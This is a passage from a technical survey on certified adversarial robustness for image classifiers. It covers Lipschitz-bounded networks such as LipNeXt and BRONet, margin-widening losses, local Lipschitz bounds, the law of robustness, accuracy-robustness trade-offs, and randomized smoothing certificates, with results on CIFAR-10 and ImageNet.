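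This procedure works on matrices but not directly on convolution filters. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter applied to one channel (one of the parallel grids of numbers inside the network) preserves all lengths only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. If the filter is much smaller than the image, it can then only shift the channel and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and orthogonal matrices. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, divided among the four directions, and uses the matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

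### Losses that widen the margin

A network with a constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero, which would make its certified radii too small to be useful. The radii commonly used on CIFAR-10 are 36/255 (about 0.14), 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively.

The simplest remedy is a hinge loss, max(0, √2 · ε − M), where the margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For ε = 36/255, an image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the margin is 0.2, so training then stops increasing the margin.

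GloRo, another method that Brau and colleagues describe, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · ε. The correct class outscores this extra class only if its certified radius is larger than ε, so ordinary training with the extra class also trains for certification. EMMA, the loss that Hu and colleagues used for LipNeXt, adjusts each rival class's score separately, which concentrates training on the rivals whose scores are close to the correct class's score.

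Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss to spend less effort on images that already have wide margins. The loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after the developer lowers its score by a fixed offset and divides all the scores by T. If β were 2, the factor (1 − p)^β would be 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.0025 for one with p = 0.95. The second image would have almost no further influence on training.

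Their reason for this design is that a network with a small Lipschitz constant L cannot give every image a very wide margin. The theorem they offer in support is weak at realistic sizes. It caps the network's complexity at L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the target margin. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the cap is about 140. The loss in the theorem ranges from 0 to 1, so a cap that high does not exclude any possible loss.

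The experiments are better evidence, although the gains are small. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with the ordinary loss to 0.284 with the new one. On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised the larger network's certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. One would expect this from a loss that produces fewer very wide margins and more moderate ones.

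### Tightening the bound around each input

A local calculation can give a tighter bound for the |x| network. Suppose the query is x = 5 and an attacker can move it by at most 1. The unit that computes ReLU(−x) then receives a number between −6 and −4, so it always outputs zero. Deleting that unit doesn't change the network's output for any input the attacker can reach, and it lowers the layer product from 2 to 1, which is the true slope there.

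Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, apply this idea to whole networks. For each input and budget ε, they compute a range for the number entering each ReLU unit. If a unit's output is constant over its range, they delete the matching row from the weight matrix before it and the matching column from the one after it. They then multiply the largest singular values of the reduced matrices to get a local bound. Deleting rows and columns never increases a matrix's largest singular value, so the local bound is never larger than the global one, though it is valid only for changes up to ε.

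They also trained networks to have more units with constant output. They put a ceiling on each ReLU, which makes its output constant for large inputs as well as negative ones, and added a penalty that pushes units towards these flat regions. They could then leave more than 45% of the rows and columns out of the calculation.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, training an eight-layer ReLU network with the local bound raised certified accuracy to 54.3%, from 51.3% with BCP, the method it extends. Clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. Applying the local bound to a network already trained with BCP raised certified accuracy only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from training the network to suit the bound.

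The gain was smaller for networks with MaxMin units. The local method reached 60.7% certified accuracy, compared with an earlier best of 59.2% with orthogonal layers. Orthogonal layers already tighten the global product, so a local calculation probably improves on it less.

The extra computation is considerable because the singular values now depend on the input, and the repeated multiplication that finds them took an average of 137 rounds for one layer. Huang and colleagues skipped this step for the 51.0% of test images that the global bound certified and the 35.2% that the network misclassified with or without an attack, which left 13.8%. A deployed system would save less computation, because without correct labels it cannot tell which unaltered queries it has misclassified.

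This method calculates a certificate from each query but doesn't smooth the network around that query, so the weights and the prediction stay the same.

Huang and colleagues state that constraining a loose global bound during training often regularises a network too strongly and reduces its capacity. Their results support this for ReLU networks, since the local bound improved both clean and certified accuracy and allowed a larger global bound early in training. But their statement concerns loose bounds, and a developer can also make the global bound tight. Suitable 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any single-score function within the slope limit, so the limit need not restrict the network as much as the layer product suggests.

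### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best results since then have come from larger networks with tight global bounds. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their reflection layers. Hu and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 figures below, which all use ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
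|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

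At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt has only a small advantage over BRONet at the smallest radius. Generated images made a larger difference than the network design, adding 12 percentage points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255. Making LipNeXt four times larger without generated images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues also found in adversarial training.

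Which network scores higher also depends on the radius. AOL, an older design with almost orthogonal layers, reached 49.0% at 108/255 without generated images, which is higher than LipNeXt's score. However, AOL's clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

ImageNet is much harder for these networks.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
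| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. Training for a radius of 1 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, so a developer must decide in advance how large a change the network should withstand. LiResNet, an earlier network that uses a Lipschitz penalty, did much worse at that radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt's improvement is less impressive, because BRONet with generated images came within half a point of a LipNeXt with more than twenty times as many weights.

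Certified accuracy kept rising with larger networks. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times wider, which takes about sixteen times as many weights. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network four times deeper added less than one percentage point.

LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its billion-weight version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. However, the certificates assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found cases where rounding made such certificates false.

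All of these radii are small. Even a change of length 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, moves each colour value by less than one step on the 256-step scale.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

None of these networks uses attention, the central operation in transformers. Transformers are the standard design for language models and are also common for images. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products between the tokens, so changing one token can change the weight of every other token.

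Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. Take the simplest case, in which each token is a single number and token j has a weight proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ) in the average for token i. If xᵢ is zero, all N tokens have equal weight. The slope of the output with respect to xᵢ is then

a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

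With a = 1 and tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7 and the slope is 67. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is about 6,667. A small move in xᵢ shifts the weight towards one of the other tokens faster when those tokens are more widely spread. The slope has no upper limit because the spread has none.

Colour values are bounded, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. But that constant depends on the range of the inputs, which inside a network depends on all the earlier layers. The resulting bound can be too large to give a useful certificate.

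Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that computes its attention weights from squared distances between tokens. With some further restrictions on the weight matrices, it has a global Lipschitz constant, but their ℓ2 bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so dividing an image into four times as many patches more than doubles the bound. LipsFormer replaces attention and the other problematic parts of a transformer, including layer normalisation, with Lipschitz versions. Layer normalisation is a problem because it rescales each token by its own spread, so its slope grows without limit as that spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these Lipschitz versions more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

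## Whether smoothness costs capacity and clean accuracy

Lipschitz-bounded networks usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks. A common explanation is that limiting the slope everywhere leaves a network with too little capacity. "Capacity" can mean the decision boundaries a network can represent, or the number of weights it needs to represent them. Other researchers attribute the lower accuracy to robustness itself, in which case it would affect every defence, however the defence smooths the model.

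### Any boundary is still possible

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has some Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody knows its value. Dividing all the scores by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so accuracy stays the same, with or without an attack. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a slope limit doesn't restrict the decisions a classifier can make. The limit does restrict a network that has to predict a number. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can follow x² above x = 0.5, where the slope exceeds 1.

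With two classes, one can also define an input's score as its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some amount changes its distance to the boundary by at most that amount, so this score is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. Its certificates are as large as possible, because the certified radius at each input is exactly the distance to the nearest change of prediction.

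Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this signed distance for a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal outline. They also assigned random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images and trained a 1-Lipschitz network until it matched 99.96% of them. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can form many different boundaries, although memorising random labels doesn't help it classify new images.

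The developer still needs an architecture that can represent these functions, and early designs could not. The "representational limitations" that Huster and colleagues described are those of ReLU networks with a limit on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which cannot compute |x| at its true slope. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved a related result for ℓ2 distances. It covers networks in which no weight matrix lengthens a vector, and each activation function acts on a single number, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. If such a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, because each layer can only preserve or shrink the gradient. ReLU preserves all of the gradient only when every unit that matters is active, and the layer is then effectively linear. The signed distance has a slope of 1 almost everywhere,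 so such a network can match it only if the boundary is flat.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which keeps the gradient's length because it only sorts the numbers in each group. With MaxMin, the version with groups of two, a network can compute |x| by sorting the pair (x, −x) and taking the larger number. They proved that GroupSort networks with suitable weight limits can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that outputs a single score as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof needs only that the networks can take the maximum or minimum of any two functions they represent, and that they can pass through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could connect. The theorem covers networks that limit the sum of the absolute weights in each row of a matrix, but orthogonal matrices worked best in practice.

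Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result with ℓ2 limits and ordinary ReLU units. Each of their layers computes

x − t · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ t ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. This layer is always 1-Lipschitz. If x is a single number, W = −1, b = 0 and t = 2, it computes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. The direct path for x carries the part of the gradient that ReLU would block. Murari and colleagues showed that these networks can approximate any single-score 1-Lipschitz function, even at a fixed width if the developer places suitably limited linear maps between the layers.

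### The limit applies to the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can have the same decision boundary as an ordinary network, but not the same margins. Brau and colleagues note that with two classes and one score, the absolute score at an input never exceeds the input's distance to the boundary, so an image 0.5 from the boundary has an absolute score of at most 0.5.

This matters because the usual training loss, ln(1 + e^(−τs)), stays high when a score is correct but small. Here s is the score, with its sign reversed for one of the classes so that a positive s means a correct answer, and τ is a multiplier that most software sets to 1. For s = 0.5 the loss is 0.47, not much better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. An ordinary network can reduce the loss by making all its scores larger, and Béthune and colleagues proved that its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero.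 A 1-Lipschitz network can reduce the loss only by moving its boundary further from the images, and it may misclassify some of them to do so.

Suppose nine training examples of class A are at position 0 on a line, and one example of class B is at 0.2. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 0.2 between the two positions. Minimising the total loss, with negative scores meaning A, gives:

| Multiplier τ | Score at 0 (nine of class A) | Score at 0.2 (one of class B) | Correct |
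|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −2.22 | −2.02 | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | −0.11 | +0.09 | 10 of 10 |

Both solutions are 1-Lipschitz. With τ = 1, the network misclassifies one of the ten examples, and the other nine have a certified radius of 2.22. With τ = 100, it classifies all ten correctly, but the largest certified radius is 0.11. The loss therefore determines the trade-off between accuracy and margin width.

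Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default loss setting, τ = 1, for the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network that had no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. As they varied the loss settings, higher clean accuracy came with lower robustness.

Both ends of that curve have drawbacks. As τ approaches zero, the network maximises the average certified radius, counting the radii of misclassified inputs as negative. Its error rate can then be close to one half even when the classes don't overlap. As τ increases, the network behaves more like an unconstrained one and needs more training images before its accuracy on new images approaches its training accuracy.

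### How many weights a smooth fit needs

The approximation theorems of Anil and Murari allow a network to be as large as necessary. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) shows how large it needs to be. Its networks need on the order of e^(−d/α) weights to approximate a function of d inputs within an error e, where α measures how many well-behaved derivatives the function has. For α above 1, the networks keep the same Lipschitz bound however small e is. Up to logarithmic factors, no family of networks of comparable complexity can do better, so controlling the slope doesn't make the number of weights grow any faster as e shrinks. But for 3,072 inputs and α = 2, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2¹⁵³⁶, so the theorem isn't useful for estimating the size of an image classifier.

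Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied the number of weights needed to fit a fixed set of training examples smoothly. There are n examples, each a list of d numbers with a label between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, and s² is the average variance of the random part. A function that predicts the average label for each input has a mean squared error of about s², so a function with a lower training error must have partly memorised the noise. For a family of functions with p weights, Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every member with a training error of at most s² − g has

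Lip(f) ≥ C · (g/s) · √(nd/p),

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes some random noise in the labels, weights of limited size, and outputs that change in a controlled way as the weights change. The most demanding assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small slope has almost the same value at almost all inputs. Formally, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

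The proof is easiest to follow when each label is randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, if an L-Lipschitz function is +1 on one share of inputs and −1 on another, the smaller share is at most about exp(−d/L²). The probability that any one such function fits all n random labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p weights contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nd/L², so L must be at least √(nd/p).

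CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) without the constants and logarithms. It also gives √(n/p), the corresponding bound for any bounded inputs from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022).

| Weights p | √(nd/p), with isoperimetry | √(n/p), without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 55.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 12.4 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
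| 64 million | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.02 |

In principle, 50,000 weights are enough to fit 50,000 labels. Reducing the bound on the slope from 55 to 1 takes d times as many weights, where d is the input dimension. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this is close to the true requirement when the inputs are well spread out. A function that adds one smooth bump around each of the n training examples has a bounded slope and uses n(d + 1) numbers.

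These figures don't show that networks on CIFAR-10 are too small. In the theorem, inputs have a typical length of about 1, whereas a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 28 on the usual scale. A slope of 12.4 in the theorem therefore becomes about 0.44 on the usual scale. With outputs of ±1, that slope would still allow a certified radius of about 2.3, far above the radius of 0.14 at which the best Lipschitz-bounded networks certify about 80% of test images.

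The constants weaken the bound much further. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with an explicit factor of 1/512, which reduces 12.4 to less than 0.03. The paper also replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. Under this condition, the original rate holds only for fairly small models (fewer than about 800,000 weights on CIFAR-10), and the paper proves a weaker bound for larger ones. The law is therefore better evidence for how the required slope changes with model size than for any particular number of weights.

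Bubeck and Sellke tried to apply it to real images, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d may be much smaller than the number of colour values. For MNIST they assumed between 15 and 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion weights. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion, and its certified accuracy was still rising with width, which is consistent with their prediction but also with many other explanations.

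Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence that size matters when they trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES. Increasing the weight of the smoothness penalty from 1 to 6 made both networks smoother, but only the smaller one lost accuracy. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The larger network's clean accuracy stayed at 99.6%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 98.1% to 98.7%.

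But a large network isn't necessarily robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which stay sensitive to small changes however many parameters they have. The law also doesn't apply to a small network if training stops before the network fits the noise, which is one reason early stopping may help adversarial training. And the law limits only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope, as long as it is steep somewhere.

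Smoothing at prediction time doesn't avoid the law by itself. Averaging a network's output over random noise adds no weights and cannot increase the difference between two networks' outputs, so the theorem also applies to the averaged model. A per-query method that compares the query with stored training images has more numbers to work with, but they count as parameters. For CIFAR-10, the stored images contain 154 million numbers, which equals nd.

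### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability q and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to η times the label plus zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

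A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the noise in the average of all d features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of that average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from η to −η. For d = 3,072, that budget is 0.11, which is small compared with the noise in each feature.

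Consider an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its weak features now look like those of class −1, so it is indistinguishable from an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. If the classifier answers +1, it is right about the attacked input and wrong about the unaltered one. If q = 0.95, the strong feature is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore gain the classifier at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general,

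robust accuracy ≤ q/(1 − q) × clean error.

On this task, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so giving up a few points of clean accuracy allows much higher robust accuracy.

The theorem covers every classifier, with or without a Lipschitz bound. A per-query method's output also depends only on the query, so it cannot distinguish the two inputs either. If real images resemble this task, smoothing only around the query involves the same trade-off.

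Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real networks. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but it reduced clean accuracy with the full training sets, and more so at larger attack budgets. This is consistent with their explanation that a robust network has to give up weak but useful features, but poor generalisation could produce the same drop.

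### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets don't have this conflict. The separation they found between classes in CIFAR-10 also holds in three other datasets. With colour values from 0 to 1, the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes were:

| Dataset | Usual budget | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
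| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so the distance-based classifier described earlier would be accurate and robust on these images. But in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the two classes overlap.

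But Yang and colleagues measured a finite set of images, and a finite sample from the Tsipras task would also look well separated, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on that task. With 3,072 weak features and 25,000 examples of each class, the closest pair from different classes would typically be almost 4 apart, more than 30 times the attacker's budget. This is because two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one of so many noisy features.

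Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They expect high accuracy to be possible because close images of different classes must be rare. But such pairs are also rare in the Tsipras task, so their rarity doesn't prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The measured distances show that some classifier is both on the images already in these datasets, but they cannot show that one exists for all new photographs.

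The separation is also no reason to prefer local over global smoothness. Yang and colleagues call their classifier locally Lipschitz, but it is globally smooth, because each of its scores is a distance to a class divided by a constant and so has the same slope limit everywhere.

Huster and colleagues had already constructed a globally Lipschitz classifier of this kind. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least an ℓ2 distance of 4.58 from any image of another class, which would allow a certified radius of 2.29 for those images. They expected the classifier to generalise poorly because it only builds a small region around each known example.

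Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in practice to training methods that either fail to make the network smooth around its data or fail to generalise. The dropout experiments mentioned earlier support the second explanation best. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with the larger smoothness penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 23.9 points to 6.0. Clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5% and accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 63.2%, while the estimated local slope fell from 5.2 to 3.3. Since dropout made the network both smoother and more accurate, at least some of the earlier loss of accuracy was not necessary for smoothness.

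On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced the slope from 13.1 to 8.1 but raised clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. With plain adversarial training, dropout made the network slightly less smooth. Yang and colleagues used a ten-step attack for these figures, so a stronger attack might reduce the robust scores. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) accept that accurate and robust classifiers should be possible on these datasets, but say the gap between that possibility and existing methods is still huge.

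### One scale for inputs at different distances

The best remaining argument for per-query smoothing is that some inputs are much closer to the boundary than others. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.392 from any other class, nearly twice the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured on that dataset.

An ideal 1-Lipschitz classifier can handle this variation with a single slope limit. If its score is the signed distance to the boundary, an image 0.1 from the boundary has a certified radius of 0.1, and an image 2 from the boundary has a radius of 2. Problems arise when a method also uses one length for every input, such as a target margin in the training loss. A large target pushes training toward giving up accuracy on images near the boundary, as in the example with ten points, and a small target does little to widen the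 margins of the other images.

Randomized smoothing also uses one length, the standard deviation of its noise. Suppose a class occupies a strip 0.2 wide, with another class on both sides, and the query is in the middle. With a noise level of 0.5, only 16% of the noisy copies stay inside the strip, so the majority vote is wrong. With a noise level of 0.05, 95% stay inside and the vote is right. For a query 2 away from a single flat boundary, noise of 0.5 is harmless and makes the vote change more slowly than noise of 0.05 would.

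Bai and colleagues likewise argue that using the same smoothing for every input tends to enlarge the regions where the prediction stays constant, which can reduce both clean and robust accuracy. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every query. A developer who has to choose one noise level for both queries in the example gets either a wrong answer on the first or a needlessly small certificate on the second.

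## Randomized smoothing with a single noise level

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answer change slowly as the input changes. It doesn't restrict the base classifier's weights or layers, so the base classifier can use attention layers, for example. The certified radii are only useful, however, if the base classifier usually classifies noisy images correctly.

Lecuyer and co-workers proved the first robustness guarantee for this method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved a guarantee with the largest radius that the votes alone can support.

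### Votes over noisy copies

To make a noisy copy of a query x, the system adds a separate Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to each colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to give such a copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

For a neural network, these probabilities can only be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues issue a certificate in four steps:

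1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer, c, as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for c.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of c, with at most a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return c with the certified radius **σ · Φ⁻¹(p)**. Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class may have led the small batch by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its probability.

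With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. If 9,000 out of 10,000 copies vote for c, the lower bound on p is about 0.89, and the radius falls to 0.61.

The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate for a given query, so 10,000 queries could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Certificates from a Lipschitz-bounded network do not carry this risk.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64.

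### Why the radius holds

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved the radius using a Lipschitz constant. Let p(x) be the exact probability that f returns class c on a noisy copy of x. They showed that, for any two inputs x and x′,

|Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ / σ.

To see why, move x in some direction u of length 1. Let Z be the part of the noise that points along u, divided by σ, and let v be 1 if the noisy copy gets a vote for c and 0 if it doesn't. Moving x forward makes copies ahead of it more likely and copies behind it less likely, in proportion to Z. The probability p therefore rises at the rate

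(1/σ) · (average of v · Z).

For a given p, this average is largest when all the votes for c come from the copies furthest ahead, those with Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Replacing any of these votes with one from further back would lower the average. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the Gaussian bell curve, so p can rise at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two cancels φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) rises at a rate of at most 1/σ in every direction. The same argument with u reversed shows that it also falls at a rate of at most 1/σ.

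An attacker who changes the query by δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. If ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the lowered value is still positive, so c keeps more than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 can lower the vote share to 75% at worst, and only a change of length at least 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

If the system also has an upper bound q on the probability of every other class, the radius becomes

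(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula. The longer formula can certify a prediction even when no class has an absolute majority. For p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula cannot certify any radius.

Using Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p makes large certified radii possible. Salman and colleagues also showed that p itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ, but that bound alone cannot certify a radius above 0.63σ, even if the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label.

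The extreme case in the proof is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is a distance t from the query, the vote share is Φ(t/σ), and the formula returns exactly t. Cohen and colleagues concluded that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the base classifier might have such a boundary.

### Sampling at the query, smoothness everywhere

Randomized smoothing samples noise only around the query, but the inequality holds for every pair of inputs, and its constant, 1/σ, doesn't depend on the base classifier. The score σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is therefore 1-Lipschitz across the whole input space, like the scores of the Lipschitz-bounded networks described earlier.

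The smoothed classifier is a fixed function defined before any query arrives, and the noisy copies only estimate its value at one point. With an exact formula for the vote shares, the system could make the same predictions without sampling.

An attacker who alters the query cannot change how smooth this function is. This is not guaranteed when the system chooses σ from the query, so methods that do so need an additional proof.

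### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p equals 1. If the true probability of c were below α^(1/n), the chance of n votes in a row for c would be below α. The best lower bound after n unanimous votes is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius the system can certify is

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For a 0.1% error rate (α = 0.001), this gives:

| Noisy copies n | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
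|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

With 10,000 copies, smoothing at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1 for any image, however reliable the base classifier is, because that radius is 4σ and certifying it takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. At σ = 0.5, the same radius is only 2σ and takes about 300 unanimous votes. Developers therefore usually raise σ when they want larger radii, although this makes each copy harder to recognise.

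### Accuracy at three noise levels

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Their base classifier removed noise with an image generator and then applied a transformer with 87 million weights. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error rate of 0.1%. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius. Accuracy at radius 0 is clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

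| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| 1.25 | 0.0% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| 1.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

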